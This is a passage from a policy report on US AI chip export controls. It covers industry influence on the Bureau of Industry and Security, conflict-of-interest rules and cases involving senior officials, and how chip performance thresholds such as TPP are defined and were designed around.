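These conversations leave little public record. American law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying, which subjects they lobby on and which agencies they contact, but not what they say. The European Commission's senior officials register their meetings, which let campaigners calculate that 77 per cent of those on AI in 2023 were with the industry, but nobody can make the same calculation for chip policy in Washington.

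Agencies get some of their expertise from the people they hire, and companies sometimes fund technical posts that a government office cannot afford. A former congressional staff member said in an interview for a 2024 study that extra technical expertise makes an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be because experts see the practical problems in a strict rule, or because experts from the industry share its view of what is extreme, and outsiders cannot tell which.

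### Influence without bribery

Those interviews come from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to identify how the industry influences AI policy. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most worked in the United States. The researchers asked each of them what AI companies wanted from policy, showed them a list of ways to influence it, and asked which mattered most at the time. Two researchers then sorted the answers independently.

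| Form of influence | What it involves | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding some facts and promoting others | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
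| Media capture | Sponsored content and close ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, invitations and speaking engagements | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

The counts show what interviewees noticed or worried about, not how much each method changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and it left out anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The list itself may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about its influence. The study was also about AI models, which were then almost unregulated, while chip companies had faced export controls for more than a year. Still, the methods do not depend on the product, and several apply well to chips.

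A company can mislead officials without lying. One interviewee remembered a cryptocurrency exchange sending former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime to a congressional hearing, where they mixed useful information with points that served the company. A chipmaker could do the same by giving accurate figures for the calculations its export chip does slowly and leaving out the ones it does fast. An official would need to know a lot about chips to notice the omission.

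Companies can also choose what the argument is about. The former congressional staff member compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which it knows better and can produce at will. Officials who spend a month with Nvidia's engineers on how many operations per second a chip should be allowed may never discuss whether China should have the chip at all.

Only one interviewee raised overload, but it is a more obvious danger at an office that handles applications all day. BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, or about 140 for every position in the licensing unit, including managers and rule writers. A long technical annex can escape scrutiny because an official with that workload doesn't have time to read it, even if nothing in it is misleading.

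Shared background and status can influence officials even when they have all the facts they need. The legal scholar James Kwak called this "cultural capture" in a 2013 study of financial regulation. Regulators may come to see the people they regulate as members of their own group, trust them because they have friends in common, or defer to them because they are rich and successful. None of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought officials identified with the AI industry the way Kwak described in finance. Status was a more common worry. One interviewee described politicians who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another said executives dismissed critics from outside the industry as out of date.

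Hopes of a later job can have a similar effect, even if no one has made an offer. It is normal for officials to move on to work that uses what they know. Export Compliance Daily reported, for example, that Benjamin Haas, BIS's chief of staff under President Joe Biden, joined a Washington advisory firm. An official who expects to look for such work may not want to make enemies in the industry. But the same hope can also give an official a reason to favour strict and complicated rules, since companies will pay more for someone who understands them.

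Later research on public comments about proposed policies complicates the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They used AI models to find and classify the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand. For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as much research. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but many comments from other groups also cited their own, and the difference was not reliable.

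This is good evidence against the version of the theory in which companies win by overwhelming officials with studies, but it is weak evidence about chip policy. BIS adopted both of its main 2026 chip rules without asking for comments first, so companies had to make their case in private, where nobody can count the sources they cite. Tran and colleagues also point out that AI companies have an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

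Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a harder line in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describing AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) starts from the same problem, that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to companies with something to gain, but draws the opposite lesson, that lawmakers who rush to regulate may expose the public to capture. That warning is reasonable for new rules on AI models but less useful for chips, where controls already exist and the industry would gain from loosening them.

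### The risk of too little industry advice

Officials who refuse to listen to the industry can write rules that don't work, such as limits that chipmakers can evade with a small design change or demands for records that no seller keeps. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is unavoidable and useful, particularly for its technical knowledge. Companies also have a selfish reason to advise well on practical details, because a badly designed rule costs them money without making anyone safer.

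In the autumn of 2025 Kessler championed BIS's "affiliates rule," which extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that career staff had warned him it would be difficult to implement. Days after the rule came out, China announced sweeping limits on exports of rare earth magnets, citing the rule as one reason. Washington soon suspended the rule under a trade truce. A person familiar with BIS's operations disputed this account, including the staff warning.

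If the account is right, it supports the case for experience more than for industry advice, since the warning came from inside BIS. An agency that keeps its specialists can learn what is practical without relying on the companies it regulates. BIS has been losing those specialists, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that it has also been engaging less with the public.

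If officials excluded the chip industry, their remaining advisers would still have interests of their own. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, universities and media companies, and that groups outside the regulated industry can also capture a regulator. In chip policy, AI developers and cloud companies have their own reasons to want tight controls. The paper favors private governance over a central regulator, but that approach would suit chip policy poorly because only a government can stop an export.

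### Expertise from outside the industry

The most direct remedy is for the government to employ its own engineers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posting *General Engineer Job in Washington, DC* (2026) offered between $121,785 and $197,200 a year in February 2026. Even at the $316,000 per post that BIS budgeted for its specialists, a hundred engineers would cost about $32 million a year, far less than the value of a single large chip order. Keeping them would be harder, because chipmakers would want to hire chip engineers who also understand export law.

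Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation show that governments can build technical teams of this kind. But both mainly test AI models. They can tell officials how far Chinese models are behind American ones, which is relevant to what the controls have achieved, but not how many chips Huawei can make. They also depend on developers' cooperation to test models before release.

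Officials can get technical advice from the Energy Department's national laboratories, which run some of the world's fastest supercomputers on AMD and Nvidia chips and know how these perform on real work. The department already reviews export licences. But the laboratories are also customers, with an interest in staying on good terms with the companies that will supply their next machine.

Independent testing laboratories, which the 2026 H200 rule uses, can confirm what a chip does, but not who will buy it or what a Chinese buyer would otherwise use. A laboratory that depends on chipmakers for its fees could also become lenient. Wei and colleagues heard a similar worry about AI auditors, who may have the wrong incentives and meet the companies' staff at conferences.

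Think tanks are most useful as sources on foreign production. The best public estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 came from a think tank, and officials could compare them with Nvidia's account. But think tanks have funders too. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said the fellows drew attention to remote catastrophes and to rules that would suit the leading AI companies. Horizon denied pushing a policy agenda.

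The complaint applies to chip policy because Open Philanthropy also paid to set up Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose researchers studied chip controls before several of its staff joined the Biden administration. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which favours strict controls. These ties don't make the research wrong, and opponents can read and criticise it, unlike a private briefing from Nvidia. But officials should ask a think tank who pays for its work, just as they would ask a company. They should ask the same about studies of capture, since RAND, a think tank, funded the 17 interviews with gifts from its supporters.

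The government could also make better use of what it already knows. GAO found that BIS did not give the Defense, Energy and State Departments ready access to all relevant information about licence applications, which it kept in several systems. BIS had also sometimes removed licence conditions without consulting the departments that had agreed on them. BIS said the conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms. Fixing both problems would cost far less than a new laboratory, and Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations to do so.

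Outside experts can't supply Nvidia's order book, so officials have to demand it from the company and compare it with the records of its manufacturer and customers. BIS has the legal power to do this, but it needs people with the time and knowledge to notice what is missing from the records.

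## Officials with money in the industry

The people best able to notice what is missing from a chipmaker's records have often worked in the technology industry or invested in it. A government that hires them gains their knowledge, but they may also profit when the industry does. The United States manages this conflict of interest mainly through section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a criminal law, and written exceptions to it. Section 208 does not cover the president, who personally made the largest decisions about chip sales to China.

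### What the law forbids

The United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) makes it a crime for executive branch officials to work on certain government matters in which they know they have a financial interest. Prosecutors do not have to show that the official took a bribe or made a bad decision. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation was wilful.

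Suppose a licensing officer at BIS owns $100,000 of Nvidia shares and is assigned Nvidia's application to sell H200s in Shanghai. A government ethics lawyer would ask five questions.

1. Does she work for the executive branch? Special government employees count, as well as permanent staff.
2. Is the application a "particular matter"? It is, because it concerns an identifiable company.
3. Would she take part "personally and substantially"? Approving the licence would count, and so would recommending a decision or giving advice on it.
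4. Does she have a financial interest? The law adds the interests of her spouse, her minor children, her business partners and any organisation she serves as a director or employee. It also adds those of any employer with whom she is negotiating a job.
5. Could the decision affect that interest? The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules, explains in *18 U.S.C. § 208* that there must be a close causal link between the two.

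The officer therefore may not handle the application. She could handle it if she hoped to work for Nvidia one day but had not discussed a job with the company, because the law covers negotiating for a job or agreeing to take one, but not wanting one.

A matter can be a particular matter without naming a company. For example, a rule that limits the performance of all exported AI chips affects a small and identifiable group of firms. Lawyers call this a particular matter "of general applicability", and section 208 applies to it. The section does not apply to a policy with much broader effects, such as a general cut in company taxes, even though that would also make Nvidia more valuable. Exceptions to section 208 are often more generous for industry-wide matters than for those that name a company, although a single export rule can be worth far more to a shareholder than any one licence.

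An official with a conflict of interest has several ways to stay within the law. The simplest is divestment, or selling the asset, which takes minutes for Nvidia shares but can take years for a stake in a private start-up. Another is recusal, where the official keeps the asset but stays out of the matter. Recusal works well for a licensing officer whose colleagues can take over the case, but an AI adviser who withdrew from AI policy could not do the job.

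The official can also ask for an ethics waiver, which is written permission to work on matters that affect the official's own financial interests. The official must first fully disclose the interest to whoever appointed them. That person must then decide, in writing and in advance, that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. Anyone can request a copy of the waiver, though the agency may withhold parts of it.

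Officials with small interests do not need an individual waiver. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* exempts mutual funds and some shareholdings. The limit for shares has long been $15,000 in a company that is a party to the matter and $25,000 in a company affected by an industry-wide rule. The licensing officer's $100,000 exceeds both limits.

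### David Sacks's two jobs

David Sacks's case tested the limits of a waiver. Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures, which has invested in hundreds of start-ups. In December 2024, President-elect Trump chose him as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He served as a special government employee, which let him remain a partner at Craft. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren cited reports that he had not wanted to leave Craft or take a full-time post that needed formal confirmation. Sacks called the arrangement "exactly what I requested", according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025).

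He was still a partner at Craft, so section 208 treated the firm's interests as his own. The table combines his holdings with Craft's. The figures for investments kept come from the Times's analysis of his public ethics filings. The figures for crypto sales come from Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, and from Warren's letter.

| | Sold, or in the process of selling | Kept |
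|---|---|---|
| Crypto | More than $200 million, at least $85 million of it his own | 20 investments |
| AI | Stakes in companies including Meta, Amazon and xAI | 449 investments with ties to AI |

The White House issued Sacks two ethics waivers. The first, dated 5 March 2025, was for crypto. According to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, it covered "particular matters of general applicability", so he could work on policy for the industry as a whole. The second was for AI. Axios (2025) reported that the White House posted it online on 13 June, although the Times dates both waivers to March. If the Times is right, the public waited at least ten weeks to read the AI waiver. In that time, Sacks flew to the Middle East and negotiated a very large sale of American chips.

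The justification for Sacks's crypto waiver was that his remaining stakes in private crypto companies were a small share of his wealth, less than 3.8 per cent of his investments. That percentage is hard to judge without the total value of his investments, which he did not have to publish. If he had $500 million of investments, for example, 3.8 per cent would be $19 million, enough to influence most people.

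The Times linked 449 investments to AI, but the waiver listed only 11 of them as AI interests. It listed the other 438 as software or hardware companies, including 41 with "AI" in their names. The White House said that many of the software companies did not yet make significant use of AI in their main business, though many probably would later. The Times's count probably overstates the conflict, because almost any software company in 2025 would advertise some use of AI. But 11 looks too low, since investors value such companies largely on what they are expected to do later.

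None of this shows that Sacks profited from chip exports. The Times named no stake in Nvidia among his holdings, and most AI start-ups use chips instead of selling them. Start-ups might even lose from exports to China if the exports made chips scarcer at home. The Times argued more broadly that spreading Nvidia's technology would help the whole AI industry, and with it his investments. That is plausible, but the connection is much looser than the close causal link that section 208 requires.

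Sacks's influence on chip policy is better documented than any profit he made from it. People familiar with the discussions told the Times that he worked to remove limits on foreign sales and repeated Huang's arguments in White House meetings. In July 2025 Sacks and Huang made their case to Trump in the Oval Office, and he cleared the sale of Nvidia chips to China before the meeting ended. Jessica Hoffman, a spokeswoman for Sacks, said he had formed his views by talking to many people, not only Huang. Nvidia said its main contact on foreign chip sales was the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

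In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers." She said they lacked rigorous and objective analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve." He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments.

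Sacks may well be right about the cost, because technology shares rose steeply after he sold. But a person can lose money by taking a job and still have a conflict of interest, because the conflict comes from the investments he kept.

His claim about the ethics office is harder to assess. According to the crypto waiver, the White House consulted the office, as the law requires, but made the decision itself. Warren wrote in May 2025 that it was unclear whether the office had supported the waiver. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the waiver was issued, and Warren's letter went to the acting director, Jamieson Greer, whose main job was to represent the United States in trade talks. Even if the office approved of everything, it was not a very independent check at the time.

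### Counting to 130 days

Sacks could keep his partnership and his pay from Craft only if he worked for the government no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. In September 2025, eight Democratic and independent members of Congress asked him how many days he had worked. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2025), includes the first two dates in the table below. The other two are calculated from the same start date, 20 January 2025, using a part-time schedule and ignoring public holidays.

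| If Sacks worked | His 130th day was |
|---|---|
| Every calendar day | 29 May 2025 |
| Every business day | 25 July 2025 |
| Three days a week | 17 November 2025 |
| Two and a half days a week | 16 January 2026 |

The White House had already said it counted only the days Sacks worked as AI and crypto adviser. Craft said he divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. This is a fair answer to the first two rows, because days off don't count toward the limit. But the ethics office counts any day a temporary official does more than a trivial amount of government work, wherever the official is. Working half of each week comes to exactly 130 days a year, which is the limit, so a few long government calls from California on his other days would have put him over.

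The letter asked for a list of the days he had worked, noting that the number was not public, so outsiders could not check whether he had kept to the limit. The number matters because the looser ethics rules depend on the job being temporary. Someone who works nearly full time on AI policy has the influence of a regular official and should face the same limits on outside income.

Sacks announced on 26 March 2026, 14 months after he started, that his time as a special government employee had ended, Reuters reported. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that an administration official confirmed his departure and that his 130 days in the role had not been consecutive. He became co-chair of PCAST, the president's science and technology council, and in September 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as Trump's top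 adviser on AI.

His new position may make a waiver easier to get. Under section 208, when a special government employee serves on an advisory committee, the appointing official only has to certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict, and does not have to find that the financial interest is too small to matter. This test suits an occasional outside adviser better than a co-chair who can speak to the president directly.

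### The president's shares

The Office of Government Ethics has advised that section 208 does not apply to the president or vice-president. A president cannot easily step aside from national decisions, and nobody above him could grant a waiver. The office has still recommended that presidents act as if the law applied to them, according to YAC News' *Trump's Nvidia stock trades and China AI chip approvals face congressional investigation* (2026).

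Trump still has to report his trades, but only in broad ranges of value. His report for the first three months of 2026 lists two large purchases of Nvidia shares. The table lists them with the main chip decisions of the period. The sources for the trades are NOTUS's *Trump Bought Corporations’ Stock as His Administration Boosted Their Business* (2026) and a letter to Trump published by Senator Warren's office (2026), which cites the rows of the official form. The source for the May decision is YAC News.

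| Date | Decision on chips | Nvidia shares bought |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell H200s to approved Chinese customers | |
| 6 January 2026 | | $500,000 to $1 million |
| 13 January 2026 | Commerce announces the new licensing policy | |
| 10 February 2026 | The administration announces approval of 41,000 more Nvidia chips for Armenia | $1 million to $5 million |
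| May 2026 | Commerce clears about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s | |

The Trump Organization, Trump's family company, told NOTUS that outside financial institutions have sole authority over the accounts and trade through automated systems. It said neither Trump nor his family has any role in the trades or is notified of them. White House spokesman Davis Ingle also said the accounts follow computer-based model portfolios. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

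The dates are weak evidence that anyone traded on secret information. Trump had announced the H200 decision four weeks before the January purchase, so any investor could have bought Nvidia shares on the same news. The accounts also made 3,642 trades in three months, or about 60 per trading day (Fortune, 2026). With that many trades in companies that depend on federal decisions, some will come just before good news by chance. On 10 February the accounts also bought large amounts of Boeing, Dell, Axon and Motorola Solutions and sold Meta, which looks more like rearranging the whole portfolio than betting on data centres in Armenia.

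Some details fit the official account less well. A member of the Trump family, replying to a post by Warren, wrote that all the family's assets were in a blind trust that invested in broad market indexes, but the report to the ethics office lists trades in individual companies. A fund that copied a broad index would also normally put far more money into Nvidia than into Axon, a much smaller company that makes Tasers, yet both February purchases were between $1 million and $5 million. Warren and her colleagues point out in their letter that the form marks some of the other purchases, including shares in Dell and Micron, as "unsolicited", which brokers usually use to mean that the client proposed the trade. They do not say this about the Nvidia purchases.

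Under the conflict-of-interest rule in section 208, an official who knows about a holding has to stay out of matters that affect it, even if a bank bought it without asking. A licensing officer who knew she owned Nvidia shares could not handle the company's application, even if a computer had picked the shares. Trump's disclosure report listed his purchases in May, the same month his administration cleared the Chinese buyers. Unless his accounts had already sold the shares, an official covered by section 208 with the same holding would have needed a waiver to take part in that decision. Because Trump is exempt, nobody had to explain in writing why the holding was too small to matter.

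The amounts are small for a man of Trump's wealth. If the Chinese sales had raised Nvidia's share price by 5 per cent, purchases of $1.5 million to $6 million would have gained $75,000 to $300,000. He had much larger political reasons to want a trade deal with China. The stronger argument for limiting his trading is that an official exporter, a foreign government and the American public should be able to trust that he makes decisions for the reasons he gives, which is easier if he owns only diversified funds or government bonds.

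### Nvidia's gift for the ballroom

A company can also benefit officials without adding to their personal wealth. According to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), Huang said under oath that in October 2025 someone from the White House asked Nvidia for $25 million towards Trump's new ballroom. Trump was then deciding whether the company could sell more advanced chips in China. Nvidia paid and asked the organisers not to name it. The Asian Age's *US Lawmaker* (2026) reported that Gregory Meeks, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, also said Huang had testified that the administration sought the donation.

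The gift soon became public. On 29 October, Semafor's *Nvidia CEO ‘proud and delighted’ to support Trump ballroom* (2025) reported that Huang had confirmed it to journalists. The amount came out a year later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post says*, described a confidential donor list that The Washington Post had obtained.

Warren wrote to Nvidia about the donation in December 2025, five days before Trump announced the H200 decision. Finkle (2025), Nvidia's vice president for external affairs, replied that the donation was "voluntary" and "purely charitable". He wrote that the money had gone to the Trust for the National Mall, a non-profit that helps maintain the area's monuments and the White House grounds, and that private donors had also paid for the Washington Monument. He did not give the amount or indicate that the White House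 had asked for the money.

The White House has rejected claims that the ballroom donations create conflicts of interest, and has argued that private money spares taxpayers the cost. The donations do save public money, but Nvidia, unlike most donors to a monument, had a request worth billions of dollars pending before the president, who wanted the ballroom built. The $25 million it gave was about an hour of its revenue at the time, so the company could easily afford the gift even if it thought it was unlikely to make any difference.

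Even if the president were not exempt from Section 208, it would not apply here, because a donation to a trust gives no official a financial interest in Nvidia. Bribery law would require proof that Nvidia gave the money in return for an official act, and no such proof is public. Apple gave the same amount without needing permission to sell AI chips to China, which suggests that the White House was raising money from large companies generally.

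According to Huang's testimony, the government approached the company, rather than the company approaching the government to buy favour. At the time, the company could hardly refuse without worrying about its licences. A simple rule against officials asking for donations from companies with pending export decisions would deal with this kind of pressure better than an investigation into motives.

### Howard Lutnick's family businesses

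Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family also has financial interests in the AI boom. Lutnick ran Cantor Fitzgerald, a Wall Street firm, for more than three decades before joining the government in 2025. He gave up his positions and transferred his ownership to trusts that benefit his children. His sons Brandon and Kyle now lead the firm. Cantor's group includes Newmark, a property company that earns fees from data centres. In 2025 Newmark helped arrange a $7.1 billion loan for a campus in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI and filled with Nvidia chips.

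Critics ask whether Lutnick can judge policy on chips and data centres fairly when his children gain from their construction. The Commerce Department says he has fully complied with his ethics agreement, including its requirements to sell assets and step aside from certain matters.

Section 208 counts the interests of an official's spouse and minor children, but not those of adult children. Lutnick could therefore solve most of his legal problem by transferring the business to his adult children. Under a separate ethics regulation, officials should consider stepping aside when a close relative is a party to a matter, but breaching it is not a crime, and the department can authorise the official to take part anyway. The exclusion of adult children is the weakest part of the law, because most parents would probably care almost as much about their adult children's fortunes as about their own.

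The link to chip exports is indirect, however. Newmark earns money when developers build and finance data centres, mostly in the United States. A licence to sell H200s in Shanghai does not obviously help it and could hurt it slightly by taking chips away from American projects. The conflict is more serious when Lutnick promotes investment in American data centres than when BIS, under his supervision, decides on sales to China. *TIMELINE*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, accuses his department of mishandling the smuggling of Nvidia chips, but that would not by itself show a financial motive.

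### The Emirati chip deal and World Liberty Financial

In May 2025, Sacks negotiated a deal to send 500,000 AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts told the Times that Nvidia could earn as much as $200 billion from it. Some White House officials worried about the number of chips because the Emirates has close ties with China, and Chinese organisations might get access to them. Supporters wanted a rich ally to build its AI industry on American rather than Chinese technology. Hoffman said none of Sacks's holdings benefited from the deal.

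The president's family had a more direct financial link to the Emirates. Trump's family founded the crypto company World Liberty Financial in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. The company issues a stablecoin, a digital token meant to always be worth one dollar. In early May 2025, about two weeks before the chip deal, it announced that MGX, an investment firm backed by the Emirati government, would use $2 billion of these tokens to invest in the crypto exchange Binance.

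A stablecoin issuer earns money by investing the dollars that customers pay for its tokens. If World Liberty put $2 billion into government debt at 4 per cent interest, it would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in use. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42, an Emirati AI company that wanted American chips.

In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million four days before Trump's inauguration. The first payment included $187 million for Trump family companies. World Liberty said the investment had nothing to do with chip policy. Trump said that he had not known about it and that his sons handled the business. The White House said he had no conflict of interest because his children managed his assets.

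There is no public evidence that anyone promised chips in return for either investment, and the policy had supporters with no stake in World Liberty. Nvidia wanted the sales, and Sacks had argued openly for spreading American technology. Investors also often want to own part of a business connected with a new president, which could be an innocent explanation for the timing of the share purchase.

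Even so, this conflict is much more serious than Trump's Nvidia shares. The family stood to gain hundreds of millions of dollars, against perhaps a few hundred thousand from the shares, and the money came from a senior official of the government that was asking for the chips. The public did not know about the 49 per cent stake when it was debating whether the chips would be safe in the Emirates. An ordinary official who owned part of a company would have had to at least raise the question with an ethics lawyer before working on a request from that company's main outside investor, but the president did not have to consult anyone.

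### A British comparison

Britain had a smaller version of the same problem with Matt Clifford, a co-founder of Entrepreneur First, which invests in new technology companies. He wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, and advised the prime minister on AI until that summer. As with Sacks, critics pointed out that the policies he recommended might benefit companies he had an interest in.

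Britain has no close equivalent of section 208. It relies mainly on advisers to declare their interests and agree with civil servants which subjects to avoid. This makes it easier to bring in an investor for a few months, and an adviser who makes an honest mistake does not risk prison. But the American system requires someone to sign a waiver that outsiders can read and criticise. Clifford's work also concerned data centres and the use of AI in Britain, so his interests did not raise the question of arming a rival.

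### What stricter rules would cost

Sacks took the job on the condition that he could stay at Craft, so a ban on waivers for people with large AI holdings would have kept him out of that job, and perhaps out of the White House. Whether this would have been a loss depends on who would have replaced him. The government needs people who understand the technology business, but few of them have to be active investors. Lutnick gave up a firm he had run for most of his working life, so strict rules do not deter every rich candidate.

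Tax is one of the larger costs of selling. A candidate who has to sell shares worth $10 million that she bought for $2 million may owe about $1.9 million in federal tax on the gain. Regular officials who must sell can postpone this tax by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds, but special government employees cannot. Congress could extend the same relief to them and then reasonably ask them to sell more.

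Stakes in private companies are harder to sell. A partner in a venture fund may find no buyer for a stake in a start-up, or may have to accept a very low price. In practice, such people usually have to either recuse themselves from some decisions or decline the job. Few who decline explain why in public, so it is hard to estimate how many candidates the rules already keep away.

The costs are lower for the engineers BIS most needs. An engineer who leaves Nvidia can sell her shares in a day, although she would lose any shares the company had promised but not yet given her. That loss could equal several years' salary, even at the top of BIS's pay range. The government could offset part of it with a signing bonus.

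The White House could make several improvements that would deter very few candidates. It could publish each waiver before the official starts work on the matters it covers, give the value of the official's remaining holdings in ranges, and keep a public record of the days a temporary official has worked. None of these would have required Sacks to sell any more shares. Some candidates would dislike the publicity, but regular senior officials already have to disclose their holdings in this way.

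## Setting the performance limit

Even officials with no financial stake in the industry need its figures to write a chip rule. Slowing China's progress in AI is too broad an aim for an exporter to apply to a particular chip, so BIS translates it into properties anyone can measure, such as the number of calculations the chip does per second. Companies can then use the numbers to work out whether they need a licence, or to design a chip that does not need one.

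### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the largest number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip could do in a second. Running or training an AI model consists mostly of such steps. The industry counts each one as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. Data sheets usually include this doubling, so TPP is usually the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length.

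The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and the formula corrects for this. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,992. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

The speeds in Nvidia's newer data sheets also need to be halved, because they assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and BIS does not count this shortcut. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for both the H100 and the H200. According to a footnote reproduced in Manuals.plus' *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, the speeds are half as high without sparsity.

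| Chip | 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 trillion | 4,992 | Up to 2,039 GB/s |
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 3,350 GB/s |
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |

The H20 figures are the widely reported ones. By these figures, the H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20, close to the factor of six that Lewis gives. TPP does not include memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can read from its memory, in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

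The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Only processing silicon made with three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area. The H100 has about 814 square millimetres of it, so its performance density is about 19.4.

BIS takes a chip's speed from the highest figure in the manufacturer's own manual or brochure. This is safe for most products, because companies like to advertise high speeds. But a company selling a chip made for China has an incentive to publish a lower figure, because that could mean it doesn't need a licence.

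### The A800 and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the AI chip rules, controlled a chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip had to have a processing performance of at least 4,800, measured slightly differently from the later TPP metric, and exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The A100 was just above the first threshold and exactly at the second, so officials probably based the thresholds on it.

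Nvidia knew roughly where the limits would be before the rule came out. The government had written to it in August 2022 to restrict the A100, the H100 and future chips that matched the A100 on both properties. AMD said in September that it could no longer sell its MI250 chip to China.

Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its connection speed cut to 400 GB/s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*, the company said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter and could not be reprogrammed to exceed the limit. Reprogramming mattered because the rule also covered chips that a buyer could speed up later. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) described the A800 as the first reported American attempt to make an advanced processor for China under the new rules.

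The H800 was an H100 modified in the same way. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) told clients that companies had reduced the connection speed of their chips for China without changing peak processing performance. The H800 therefore had more than three times the rule's threshold for processing performance, but its slower connections kept it outside the controls.

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results, so slower connections make them spend more time waiting. But engineers can reduce the waiting by dividing the work so that the chips exchange less, or by having them exchange data while they calculate. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. More than a year earlier, BIS had written that some uncontrolled chips were "nearly comparable" to controlled ones for training AI models.

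### The 2023 revision

In October 2023 BIS removed connection speed from the test, although it said in reply to one public comment that it had kept that measure. Slow connections could no longer exempt a chip from control. The new limits for data centre chips going to China were as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
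| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

Chips that companies neither designed nor marketed for data centres were exempt below a TPP of 4,800. Above that, exporters could use the notice procedure, under which BIS and the other departments had 25 days to review the chip and could require a licence. These rules kept most gaming chips out of the strictest controls, but they made a chip's legal status depend partly on how the company advertised it.

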